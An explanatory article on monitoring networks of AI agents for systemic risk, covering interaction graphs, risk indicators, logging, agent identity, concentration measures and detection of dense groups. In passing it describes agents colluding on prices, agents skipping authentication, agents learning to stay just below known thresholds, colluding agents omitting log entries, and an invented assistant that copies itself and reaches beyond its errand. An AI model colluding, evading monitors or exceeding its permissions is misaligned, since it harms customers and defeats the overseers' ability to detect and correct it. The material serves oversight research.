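# Monitoring networks of AI agents for systemic risk: indicators, collusion detection and speed

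## What does it mean to monitor a network of AI agents for systemic risk?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal with limited human direction, such as calling software tools, sending messages, or buying and selling. Agents that exchange messages, tasks, money or data form an agent network. If they pay each other for goods or services, the network is also an agent market. Systemic risk is the risk that failures or harmful conduct will arise from the connections in a system or spread through them. The term comes from finance, where it refers to the possible collapse of an entire market or financial system. Monitoring an agent network for systemic risk means measuring how the agents interact while the network runs, and acting on certain readings before harm occurs.

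*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a small network of agents that writes a financial analysis. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the assignment. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D, which can run code, works out the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. No single agent could have done the whole job. Here A delegates the work, but Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents will also buy missing skills from one another. A would then be a customer of B, C and D, which might belong to three different companies and serve many other customers at the same time.

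An interaction graph is built from such a network's logs and shows agents as points and their messages, payments or delegated tasks as links. The graph for one financial report has four points, while the graph for a market may have many thousands. Most of what a monitor can measure is a property of the graph or of what travels along its links.

### What a check of each agent misses

Suppose that Agent C misreads one figure and reports thousands as millions. D's arithmetic is correct and A accurately summarises what it received, but the report is still wrong. If other agents trade on the report, the error becomes a cascade. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes a larger case in public welfare. One office's agent wrongly marks an applicant as "high-risk". Agents in other departments treat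 the mark as fact and scrutinise the applicant accordingly. The applicant reacts defensively, and the system takes in those reactions as new data that seem to confirm the mark. The scenario is hypothetical but based on real failures of automated welfare systems in the Netherlands and Australia.

Control can also concentrate without any single agent misbehaving. Darius and his co-authors cite an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which agents derived from the same language model played a naming game and settled on shared words. Once the minority using a rival word reached a critical size, the whole population switched to it, though each agent was only going along with the others. Darius and his co-authors infer that a small coordinated group could steer a population toward harm. This is plausible, but an agent loses nothing by switching words, and harmful conduct may meet more resistance.

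The third case is collusion, in which agents coordinate to benefit themselves at the expense of others in ways the operator or the rules do not allow. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally and by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond, Chan and colleagues, who discuss the study in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude. A program that responds to a rival's price looks ordinary on its own, and the harm appears only when one compares the prices of both stations. Economists call collusion tacit when the parties reach it by observing and responding to one another's conduct, without an agreement or messages.

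Hammond and colleagues also tested directly how well good individual behaviour carries over to a group. They trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Pairs of models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40, although each model had learned a workable rule. They designed the test to produce a clash and used models that are now old, so the result shows that such failures can happen but is weak evidence of how often they do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that evaluations of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents.

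Rushby, cited by Darius and colleagues, identifies two ways that safe components can form an unsafe system. They may interact in ways nobody anticipated, or they may behave unexpectedly over a known connection. A monitor therefore has to look for links that should not exist and watch what passes over the intended ones.

### Two ways of sorting the risks

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what people want from the agents and by how far the agents' own goals agree. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together, as in the driving test. Conflict, which they define broadly, is any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. Their example is a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models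 kept the resource from collapsing only about 54% of the time. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating, but greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse.

Two agents that tell each other their next moves are cooperating legitimately if they run the same warehouse but colluding if they sell to the same customers, though their messages may be identical. A monitor therefore needs a statement of which agents should be competing with each other, in addition to the logs. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between language models in simulated markets, reports that Idowu and colleagues count this "boundary problem" among the open challenges.

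Beside the three failure modes, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can bring any of the failures about:

- information asymmetries, where some agents know what others do not;
- network effects, where a small change in agents or links changes the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or users' choices favour undesirable behaviour;
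- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other;
- difficulties of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, where a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack;
- multi-agent security, meaning attacks and weaknesses that exist only because there are many agents.

Darius and colleagues start from the pattern that the trouble follows. They identify 17 risks and group them into seven categories.

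| Category | What goes wrong | Risks in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Agents exchange too little, communicate opaquely, or overreact to changes in what they observe | Inadequate communication; uncontrollable communication; observation sensitivity |
| Start-up | Early and possibly mistaken decisions spread and harden | Initial signal propagation |
| Limit | Over time the system settles into a harmful course | Collective quality deterioration; strong coupling; herding; strategic misalignment |
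| Exit | Agents stop trusting the system and leave it | Emergent distrust |
| Coalition-building | Subgroups form against the rest, or come to control it | Echo chambers; power imbalance; tacit collusion |
| Resource management | Agents exhaust a shared resource or divide it unfairly | Mismanagement of shared resources; discriminatory allocation |
| Complexification | Simple problems combine into system-wide ones | Unpredictable evolution; lack of system-level safety; chaotic negative behaviour |

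The attention to time is the most useful part for anyone designing a monitor. Limit risks are stable by definition. Agents that have all drifted into the same bad habit produce smooth data, so an alarm that responds only to sudden changes will miss the problem. The list is exploratory and rests on a literature review and two invented scenarios, one about welfare and one about an electricity grid. The paper describes it as neither comprehensive nor representative of all domains, and leaves prevention to later work.

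### Key risk indicators

Banks have long dealt with a related problem called operational risk. The Basel Committee, the international committee of banking supervisors, defines it in its guidance *Operational risk* (2026) as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. A standard tool for managing it is the key risk indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold and a prescribed response. The indicator is meant to signal rising risk before harm occurs.

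The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), a guide from a professional body for risk managers, explains risk indicators with an example from a trading firm. Dealers make trades, a separate team confirms the details with the other party, and a third team settles the payment. For the settlement team, the number of unconfirmed trades is a risk indicator, because those trades are more likely to fail at settlement. The confirmation team uses the same number to measure how well its control works, and the dealers can treat it as a count of their errors. So an indicator needs an owner, someone who uses the number to track a particular risk.

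A breach of the threshold may mark a significant change in risk that calls for prompt action, so the firm should decide beforehand who will act. In the Basel Committee's scheme, the business unit monitors and reports its own risks, an independent risk department challenges that work, and auditors or other independent reviewers examine both. The board approves the limits and must provide for breaches to be detected and fixed promptly.

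Indicators can also be leading or lagging. A leading indicator points to trouble that is still building. Rising staff turnover, for instance, can precede fraud and processing errors. A lagging indicator records events that have already happened and could happen again.

One indicator for the financial-report network might be the share of C's extracted figures that reach D before a person or program has compared them with the original filing. The threshold could be 5%, a number chosen here only for illustration. The indicator's owner would be the company that runs Agent A, and if the share exceeded the threshold, A would stop using C's figures until a person had checked a sample. This would be a leading indicator, while the number of reports withdrawn last month would be a lagging one.

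Two cautions from banking also apply to monitoring agents. According to the chapter on indicators in *Mastering Operational Risk*, a handbook, many firms have identified several hundred indicators and try to manage their business by them, which is too many for each to be "key". The Institute of Operational Risk adds that indicators may give an incomplete picture and cannot replace a proper risk assessment. Its definition refers to monitoring *identified* exposures, and this is where the analogy with agents is weakest. A bank knows what a failed settlement is before it starts counting unconfirmed trades, but nobody will have described some of the harms in the table above before they occur.

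### What DeepMind's researchers propose to track

Tomašev and colleagues carry the idea over to agents. They imagine a controlled market in which agents trade, with monitoring as one of four layers of defence, and they want the market to track interactions, transactions, dependencies and information flows continuously. From these records overseers should be able to identify:

- critical nodes, such as an Agent C that reads filings for hundreds of orchestrators and whose failure would disrupt them all;
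- how computing resources are distributed and who uses them;
- who has access to shared digital or physical goods;
- where power is concentrating;
- paths along which malicious collusion could take place.

The paper calls for security protocols that define and track key risk indicators for such networks, but does not supply a finished set. Its most specific quantities are the suggested triggers for circuit breakers, rules that automatically slow or halt activity: a rapid rise in how often agents transact with each other, one group's unusual capture of resources, and the rate at which the network produces new tools.

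The authors argue that monitoring should happen in real time because preventive rules cannot cover behaviour or forms of collusion that nobody foresaw. Some failures will therefore have to be caught as they develop. Agents may also interact far more often than human overseers can follow, so the authors want automated tools. They consider using weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones, but concede that the safety of this arrangement needs more study. They also want some thresholds hidden, because agents may learn to stay just below a known limit.

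Their other reason is more speculative. They think artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, with no clear moment of arrival. The monitor should therefore also look for sudden jumps in what the agents can solve collectively, especially when resources and coordination grow at the same time, and for clusters in the interaction graph that become a lasting core. This is difficult even in theory, because agents can be copied, deleted and restarted, or can act through proxies, so a point on the graph has no fixed identity. The rest of the list is useful even to someone who doubts the patchwork hypothesis, since cascades and cartels can do damage however intelligent the agents are.

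The paper proposes all of this but reports no trial and gives no values for the thresholds. The authors acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice. They also assume that the market already provides tamper-resistant logs and ties every agent to a legal owner.

### How to score a monitor

Anyone testing a monitor would have to report how often it is right. For example, a monitor might score six exchanges between agents for suspicion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two harmful exchanges score 0.9 and 0.6, and the four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If the operator sets the alarm at 0.5, the monitor catches both harmful exchanges and wrongly flags one harmless one. Its recall, the share of harmful exchanges it catches, is then 100%, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless exchanges it flags, is 25%. With the alarm at 0.8, recall falls to 50%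 and the false-alarm rate to zero.

Both numbers change with the threshold, so researchers often also report AUROC, which does not. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The example contains eight pairs of one harmful and one harmless exchange. The harmful exchange scores higher in seven of them, and in the other it scores 0.6 against 0.7 for the harmless one, so the AUROC is 7/8, or about 0.88.

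A monitor can score well on any of these measures and still be unusable. In a network with 100,000 exchanges a day, ten of them harmful, a monitor with perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of only 1% would raise about 1,010 alarms a day, about 1,000 of them false.

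## What has to be recorded, and who can see it?

A monitor can find only the patterns that appear in its log records. In an agent network, each record should include the sender and receiver, the time, the type of interaction, the content, any payment, the tools used, the parent task (the job that led to the exchange), and each agent's underlying model and legal owner. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft format from OpenTelemetry, covers most of these fields. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines shared formats for recording what software does. In this format, each operation, such as calling an agent or a tool, leaves one record.

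| Field | What a monitor can do with it | What OpenTelemetry's format offers |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | Draw a link between two agents | An ID for the agent called; the monitor infers the caller from the parent record |
| Time | Put events in order | Start and end of each operation |
| Type of interaction | Separate delegation from other contact | A required operation name |
| Content | Look for errors or forbidden agreements | Message text, only if the operator opts in |
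| Payment | Follow the money | No field |
| Tools used | See what an agent did outside the conversation | A separate record for each tool call |
| Parent task | Trace a result back to its causes | A link to the parent record, and a conversation ID |
| Underlying model | Find agents that could fail together | The model requested, the model that answered, and a provider name |
| Legal owner | Find who is responsible, and group one firm's agents | No field |

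OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider name may differ from the company whose model ran, because many hosting services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other models. A monitor that relied on that name could overcount the agents that depend on OpenAI.

The format is also still changing. According to a version history from the database company Greptime (2026), one release replaced the provider field with a new one, and a later release added records for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents connect to tools and data. OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep producing the old version by default, so two firms can both follow the conventions and still produce logs that do not match. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved this work to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it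 by 21 August.

An operator that does not want to store a message can keep its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. Identical messages have identical hashes, so a monitor can follow a message from agent to agent without reading it. The monitor can also check later that a firm has handed over the original. But changing one character produces an unrelated hash, so the monitor loses track of a message once an agent rephrases it. Hashing also does little to hide a short, predictable message such as "sell", because anyone can hash the likely words and compare the results.

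### From six records to a graph

Suppose the four agents writing the financial report produce the first five records below. The sixth comes from Agent E, an orchestrator at another company that also pays Agent C to read documents.

| Record | Time | Sender | Receiver | Type | Payment | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | A | B | Task: find filings | 2 cents | none |
| 2 | 09:00:05 | B | C | Data: filings | none | 1 |
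| 3 | 09:00:06 | A | C | Task: extract figures | 5 cents | none |
| 4 | 09:00:09 | C | D | Data: figures | none | 3 |
| 5 | 09:00:10 | A | D | Task: work out trends | 4 cents | none |
| 6 | 09:00:12 | E | C | Task: extract figures | 5 cents | none |

The monitor can turn these into an interaction graph as follows:

1. List each name in the sender and receiver columns once. This gives five points.
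2. Draw an arrow from sender to receiver for every record. When the same pair appears again, add the new record to the existing arrow, for example by summing the payments. No pair repeats here, so the graph has six arrows.
3. Separate the arrows by type. Four carry tasks and payments, and C receives 10 of the 16 cents paid. The other two carry data, from B to C and from C to D.
4. Use the times and parent tasks to trace causes. If D's trends are wrong, the monitor can go back through record 4 to C and through record 2 to B. It can rule out E's request, which reached C three seconds after C had sent its figures to D.
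5. Attach the model and legal owner to each point. If B, C and D all run on one model, a single fault could affect all three.

A monitor with payment data alone would draw only four arrows and miss the path by which C's misread figure reaches D.

The names given to agents matter as much as the arrows between them in the graph. If C's operator runs two copies under separate names and the second copy handles record 6, the graph splits into two unconnected pieces. C no longer appears to serve two companies, although a fault in its software would still affect both.

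The opposite error, many agents under one name, may be more common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the access codes for a software service, and the rest let agents use people's credentials. When agents share credentials, a log may show dozens of them as one very busy agent.

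### Which agent was it?

The term "agent" can refer to several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the agent (a model with particular instructions and tools), the workload (one running copy of that agent) and the authority that a person or firm has delegated to it. Thousands of workloads may run from one agent at the same time. A log should therefore identify both the agent and the workload, so that a monitor can group an agent's workloads when looking for shared faults and separate them when tracing a particular message.

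Cryptography can make these identifiers hard to fake. A decentralized identifier (DID) gives an agent a permanent name that does not depend on a central issuer. The agent signs its actions with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that an attacker cannot forge the signature without the private key. The operator can also replace the key without changing the identifier, which *SoulAuth* (2026) stresses for long-running agents.

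But a signature proves only that the signer had the key. Anyone who copies an agent together with its key gets a second agent that signs as the first. Giving each running copy its own short-lived key reduces this problem. SPIFFE, a system for identifying software processes, checks properties such as the program image and the cloud machine before it issues a certificate, and the company Block already uses it in production. Otsuka and colleagues point out that even this authenticates the container and not its content, so a malicious instruction hidden in a document can redirect an agent a second after it has passed the check. Another proposal they describe puts a hash of the model's parameters in the identity document, so that a change of model invalidates the identity, but this would not reveal that an unchanged model had been manipulated.

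Agents may also fail to use the checks they have. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a test by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which language-model agents could authenticate one another with decentralized identifiers (DIDs) and signed credentials, but some pairs agreed to skip the step. The software that carries the messages should therefore enforce authentication.

Sub-agents also make it harder to verify who authorised an action. When a person authorises one agent, a current access token can name both of them, and the service that receives it can check who is acting for whom. If that agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service verify the chain back to the person. Each delegation should narrow what the next agent may do, but services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. MCP tools make tracing harder still because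 their records go into separate logs and do not refer back to the request that authorised the call.

Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which agents use to find and call one another, each agent publishes a card with its name, skills and login requirements. The publisher can sign the card, but no third party confirms that the information on it is true. In October 2025, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued guidance calling for organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents. The US standards institute NIST had published only a concept paper on agent identity when Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026.

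*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an invented story to show what an investigator could face without a registry. An AI assistant offers to speed up a homeowner's internet connection, and the homeowner accepts. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's agents and uses a swarm of small open-source ones. Months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the agent that approved the route.

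"Thin" identity links an action to a responsible person, while "thick" identity distinguishes the agents themselves by their goals. A monitor can do a great deal with thin identity alone. If the registry kept each agent's owner, parent, start and end after the agent was deleted, an investigator could find out who owned the vanished agents and ask the owners for records.

Thick identity matters when copies act together, because a group of copies with one goal may behave as a single agent while appearing as many points on the graph. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI agents, that must attach a unique digital certificate to every action. They expect the agents in charge to share control only with agents that have the same goals, because others could waste the company's money. The certificate would establish ownership, but nobody has tested at scale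 whether these incentives would keep control among agents with the same goals.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An operator can edit its logs to hide something, but a hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each new record includes the hash of the one before it, so changing record 3 changes its hash, which no longer matches the value in record 4. The operator could recalculate the rest of the chain, but the new hashes would not match one it had already deposited with an outsider, such as an auditor. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from a blockchain project, proposes a log that accepts only additions, with entries signed by secure hardware. The paper has not passed peer review, and its financial example is a design rather than a trial.

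A chain protects a record only after it has been added, so an agent that writes its own log can falsify an entry beforehand or leave it out. It is safer for the platform that carries the message to write the record, or for sender and receiver to keep separate logs that a monitor can compare. Two colluding agents could still omit the same exchange from both logs.

### What each party sees

No single company normally holds all the fields in the table above. What each can see follows from its part in the transaction:

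| Party | Usually sees | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text entering and leaving its model, including requests for tools, and the customer's account | Agents on other models, and effects that nobody reports back to its model |
| Deploying firm | Full logs of its own agents | Other firms' instructions, models and dealings with third parties |
| Marketplace | Accounts, offers and sales on its platform | Messages and sales elsewhere |
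| Payment network | Payer, payee, amount and time | The reason for the payment, and exchanges without one |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Records that nobody kept, and firms outside its sector or country |

The first row also doesn't apply if a firm downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and runs it on its own computers, because then no provider sees the traffic.

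In a hypothetical example, three selling agents, P, Q and R, fake sales to each other because buyers prefer sellers with long records. P pays Q $100 for a dataset, Q pays R $99 for another, and R pays P $98 for a third. The agents have recorded $297 in sales, while P has lost only $2 and the others have gained $1 each. Each agent runs on a different provider's model. P's provider can see that P bought from Q and sold to R, which looks like ordinary trade. It cannot see Q's payment to R, which closes the loop. Each of the other providers also sees two payments and misses the third.

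If all three sales took place on one marketplace, its operator could find the loop. If they took place on three, a payment network that handled all the transfers could still find it, but would not know whether the datasets were worth anything. The providers could also find it together by sharing only names, times and amounts. They would need common identifiers, because they could not link the sales if one provider knew Q as "seller 88" and another as "account 17". A single loop may be innocent, but the same loop every hour would justify a closer look. Tomašev and colleagues call the difficulty of assigning responsibility among so many participants the "problem of many hands", and accept that centralised oversight may not be possible.

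### What financial authorities collect

Regulators could in principle assemble these partial views, and financial regulators have more practice than most. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes their progress in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Its survey in early 2025 drew 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, most commonly through questionnaires to financial firms, and a small majority of those questionnaires were voluntary. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data annually, and none did so more often.

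The report suggests dozens of indicators, including these:

| Subject | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Share of institutions using AI, by purpose and size; AI patents and job advertisements |
| Outside providers | Number of critical services that depend on one provider; time and cost of switching |
| Market correlations | Number of institutions using each popular model or data source; how far trading systems act without people |
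| Cyber risk | AI-related attacks, internal incidents and incidents at suppliers |
| Model risk and governance | Share of AI among a firm's models; problems that supervisors find; extent of automated decisions |
| Fraud and disinformation | Fraud cases involving generative AI; customer complaints |

Market correlations are the category closest to the risks of an agent network, and the one with the weakest data. The Board states that direct indicators, such as a measure of interactions between AI models, are not available, so it lists only proxies in this category. Counting the institutions that use the same model shows that they might act alike, but not that they do. The report also cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices were all associated with ChatGPT outages. Because an outage removes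 the same tool from many investors at once, these public data are evidence that investors depend on a common tool, but they don't show whether the investors' systems affect one another.

In surveys, some firms that modify a supplier's model report it as "third-party" and others as "internally developed", so the same dependence can appear in one firm's figures but not in another's. Authorities that ask which AI services are critical tend to rely on the firms' own judgement. The surveys also generally leave out the AI providers, many of which are outside financial regulators' authority.

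More frequent data tend to be less detailed. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, but not whether a bank uses it to draft emails or to trade. The survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority is more detailed, but two years passed between its 2022 and 2024 results. In that time, the top three model providers went from 18% to 44% of the providers that firms named. Annual figures can still reveal a dependence that builds slowly, but they come too late to stop a failure that spreads in minutes. None of the Board's indicators records who sent what to whom.

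### The price of pooling records

The obvious remedy is to combine the logs, but a shared archive would create its own risks. OpenTelemetry warns that message fields are likely to contain personal data and lets operators shorten or filter them. Even without the message text, a purchasing agent's logs could expose a firm's suppliers, prices and plans. Access to one another's current prices in the archive might also help competitors collude. Firms should therefore send their records to an independent body that does not share individual firms' data with other firms.

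The Financial Stability Board found that collecting data is expensive for both firms and authorities, and that firms may hesitate to disclose details publicly. It recommends that authorities within a country share more data with each other, which would save firms from answering the same questions twice. This is a smaller step than pooling transaction logs across companies.

Some privacy tools would also hinder the monitor. With a zero-knowledge proof, an agent can show that it holds a valid credential without revealing what the credential contains. Otsuka and colleagues value such proofs partly because they can stop companies from linking an agent's appearances in different places. But a monitor needs those links to find the loop between P, Q and R. One compromise is to give each agent the same pseudonym with every provider and let only the independent body look up its owner. Someone who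 already knows a few of the trades could still work out who is behind a pseudonym.

The most defensible arrangement is probably for firms to pool pseudonyms, times, interaction types and amounts routinely, but keep the message text themselves. Each firm would deposit hashes of its messages so that it could not alter them undetected before an investigation. For some questions, such as whether many firms' agents are making the same decisions, investigators can also measure correlation without pooling client data. This arrangement is weakest against agents that agree on something in their messages while their payments look normal, because nothing in the pooled data would give an investigator a reason to ask for the messages.

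## How can a monitor see that traffic, resources or dependence are concentrating?

Competition authorities have measured concentration for decades, and their usual measure also works for agents. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of all the market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one participant's share in percent. Because the shares are squared, one large participant raises the index more than several small ones with the same total share. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, on how American authorities judge concentration in merger cases, gives an index of 10,000 for a single firm, 2,000 for five equal firms and 1,667 for six. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same index.

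In an agent network, the shares can be of payments, messages, delegated tasks or computing time. The harder choice is whose shares to count.

### Ten agents, three answers

Suppose ten agents each have 10% of a market. The index, counted by agent, is 10 × 10² = 1,000. Six of the agents run on model A, three on model B and one on model C, so counting by underlying model gives 60² + 30² + 10² = 4,600. If one company owns four of the agents and the other six have separate owners, counting by owner gives 40² + 6 × 10² = 2,200.

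| Unit counted | Shares | Index | Equivalent number of equal participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Ten of 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Owner | One of 40%, six of 10% | 2,200 | 4.5 |
| Underlying model | 60%, 30%, 10% | 4,600 | 2.2 |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A customer who worries about prices should count owners, because agents with the same owner have little reason to compete. Anyone who worries about a fault in a model should count models, since a fault in model A would reach 60% of the market at once. Counting agents shows how evenly the work is spread but reveals little about either danger, so a dashboard that reported only the first row would make the market look healthy despite both.

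Even "model" can be ambiguous. If four of the six agents used a modified version of model A under another name, the index by model name would be 20² + 40² + 30² + 10² = 3,000, although a weakness in the original might affect all six. If an agent uses several models, the monitor can divide the agent's market share among them in proportion to its calls. An agent with 10% of the market that sends 70% of its calls to A would then add 7 percentage points to A's share.

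American authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. They presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30% of the market, though the companies can try to rebut this. These figures come from the 2023 guidelines, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission decided to keep under the second Trump administration, according to The Global Legal Post. The European Commission is revising its own guidelines. According to Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU*, the Commission's draft treats a merger as probably harmless if the index afterwards is below 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000 with a rise of less than 250. A merger can also qualify on the basis of low market shares, and all these limits are only indicative. Koenig (2026) wrote in September,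 in *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*, that the final text was due by the end of the year.

The ten-agent market is well below the American threshold when measured by agent, but well above it when measured by owner or model. The thresholds apply to mergers, however, and do not transfer easily to operators changing the models behind their agents. If one of the three agents on B switched to A, the index by model would rise from 4,600 to 5,400, an increase eight times the 100 points that American authorities consider significant. In a market of 1,000 equal agents with the same split between models, one such switch would add only about 6 points. A monitor using the 100-point rule would raise an alarm at every switch to A in the small market, and would miss a slow drift in the large one unless it added up the changes over time.

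The American thresholds are also based on long experience with competition, yet the authorities raised them in 2010 and later returned to the 1982 levels after concluding that these better reflected the risks. Nobody has comparable experience of how concentrated a network of agents can safely be.

### Resources under one owner

Sales can be spread more evenly than the resources behind them. A monitor can calculate the share of computing power or funds held by all agents under one owner:

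owner's share = resources held by the owner's agents ÷ resources held by all agents

The company with four agents has 40% of the sales. If it uses 700 of the 1,000 processors in the market, it has 70% of the compute. That may only mean that its agents do harder work. But if its share of compute rose from 40% to 70% in a week with no change in sales, the monitor would have a reason to investigate.

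This measure depends on knowing the owners. A company that registers its agents through several shell firms will look like several small owners, so Tomašev and colleagues would verify each agent's legal owner, including the owners of agents that other agents create. Their proposed market would also quarantine the agents involved and limit their resources if a group of agents monopolised computing power or one agent started producing new agents very quickly. The share also omits anything outside the monitor's records, such as processors that a company rents elsewhere, and it can't reveal separate owners acting together. Funds are easy to move, so a daily average is more reliable than a balance taken at midnight.

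### Critical nodes

These shares don't describe an agent's position in the network. Suppose one agent checks identities for everyone else and earns 1% of all payments. It adds only one point to the index, but the market may stop without it. The monitor needs the interaction graph to find such agents.

Degree centrality is the simplest measure:

degree centrality of v = number of agents linked to v ÷ (n − 1)

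Here n is the number of agents in the graph. In the five-agent graph drawn from the six log records above, Agent C, the document reader, has links to all four others and scores 1. Agent A, the orchestrator, has links to three and scores 0.75.

Betweenness centrality measures how often an agent lies on the route between others:

betweenness of v = sum, over all pairs s and t, of (shortest paths from s to t through v ÷ all shortest paths from s to t)

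If paths must follow the arrows, C has a betweenness score of 2, because it lies on the only shortest path from B to D and the only one from E to D. The other agents score zero. Even A does, although no work would begin without it, because betweenness counts only paths that pass through an agent, and in these records A only starts them. C's score is too high, because E's request came too late to affect the figures that C sent to D. A monitor that counts only paths whose steps occur in chronological order gives C a score of 1.

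*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that on Moltbook, a social platform whose users are language-model agents, the number of links an agent made by commenting or replying correlated strongly with its betweenness (r = 0.875). Calculating betweenness takes a lot of computation in a large network, so a monitor could start with the agents that send to the most others and calculate exact betweenness for only some of them. It would need another way to find exceptions, such as an agent that sends to few others but is the only link between two busy groups.

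A dense core can hide the agents that connect separate communities. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) linked Moltbook agents that took part in the same topic forums and found such a core, with smaller clusters around it. The connecting agents became visible only after the analysis filtered out weak ties and agents active in a single forum. Because the choice of filter affects which agents look critical, an operator should try more than one.

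Both measures count connections regardless of their value. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) points out that a well-connected agent may provide little useful information. It adds that similarity of content doesn't reliably indicate usefulness either, because a message that repeats much of an earlier one can still change the receiver's next decision. A high score also doesn't show whether an agent is a good or bad influence, because highly connected agents redistribute reliable and unreliable information alike, according to *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026).

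### Dense groups that last

A group of agents can become important without any member standing out. Two standard methods for finding such groups are community detection and k-cores.

Community detection divides the graph into groups with more links inside them than expected by chance. Many algorithms put each agent in exactly one group, which is a poor fit because one document-reading agent may work for several teams. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a simulated world, used an algorithm that allows groups to overlap. Every agent starts with its own label. In each round, an agent receives one label from each neighbour's collection and adds the most common one to its own. After many rounds, agents that share a frequent label form a group, and an agent with two frequent labels belongs to two groups. A language model then read each group's logs and described how the group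 was organised.

A k-core is a set of agents in which each has links to at least k others in the set. To find one, the monitor deletes every agent with fewer than k remaining links, and repeats this until there are none left to delete. In the five-agent graph, ignoring direction, the search for a 2-core removes only E, which has one link, and leaves A, B, C and D. The search for a 3-core first removes B, D and E. This leaves A and C with one link each, so they are removed too, and there is no 3-core.

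*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* found a group of 140 agents on Moltbook in which each had links to at least 49 others. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) also found a small, dense core there, containing only 0.9% of the agents, and a large, thinly connected periphery. These methods can therefore find tight groups among real agents, but they don't show that the groups are doing anything together. Commenting on a post takes an agent almost no effort, so the network could look quite different in a market where agents pay for work.

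A monitor also needs to check whether a group lasts. *TerraLingua* built its graph from all interactions over the whole simulation, and warns that a community in the graph may include agents whose lifespans never overlapped. A chain of parents, offspring and shared objects can connect them. To find groups that persist, a monitor can divide the log into periods such as weeks, look for groups in each, and compare their members. If a group contains A, B, C and D in one week and A, C, D and F in the next, three of the five agents appear in both, an overlap of 60%. Operators would have to decide how much overlap counts as the same group, and renamed or restarted agents would artificially lower the figure.

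Tomašev and colleagues would treat dense, stable groups as one sign of a patchwork general intelligence. A network would count as one if it could routinely solve tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a broad enough range of subjects. Since a network may reach that point gradually, they would watch trends as well as thresholds.

In a hypothetical test, four agents each try the same 100 tasks alone, and at least one agent succeeds on 65 of them. The group then solves those 65 and another 15. Only the 15 count as joint ability, because the group could solve the other 65 by passing each task to the right member. Comparing the group's 80 with the best single agent's score, which might be 40, would overstate joint ability, because much of that gap comes from good routing.

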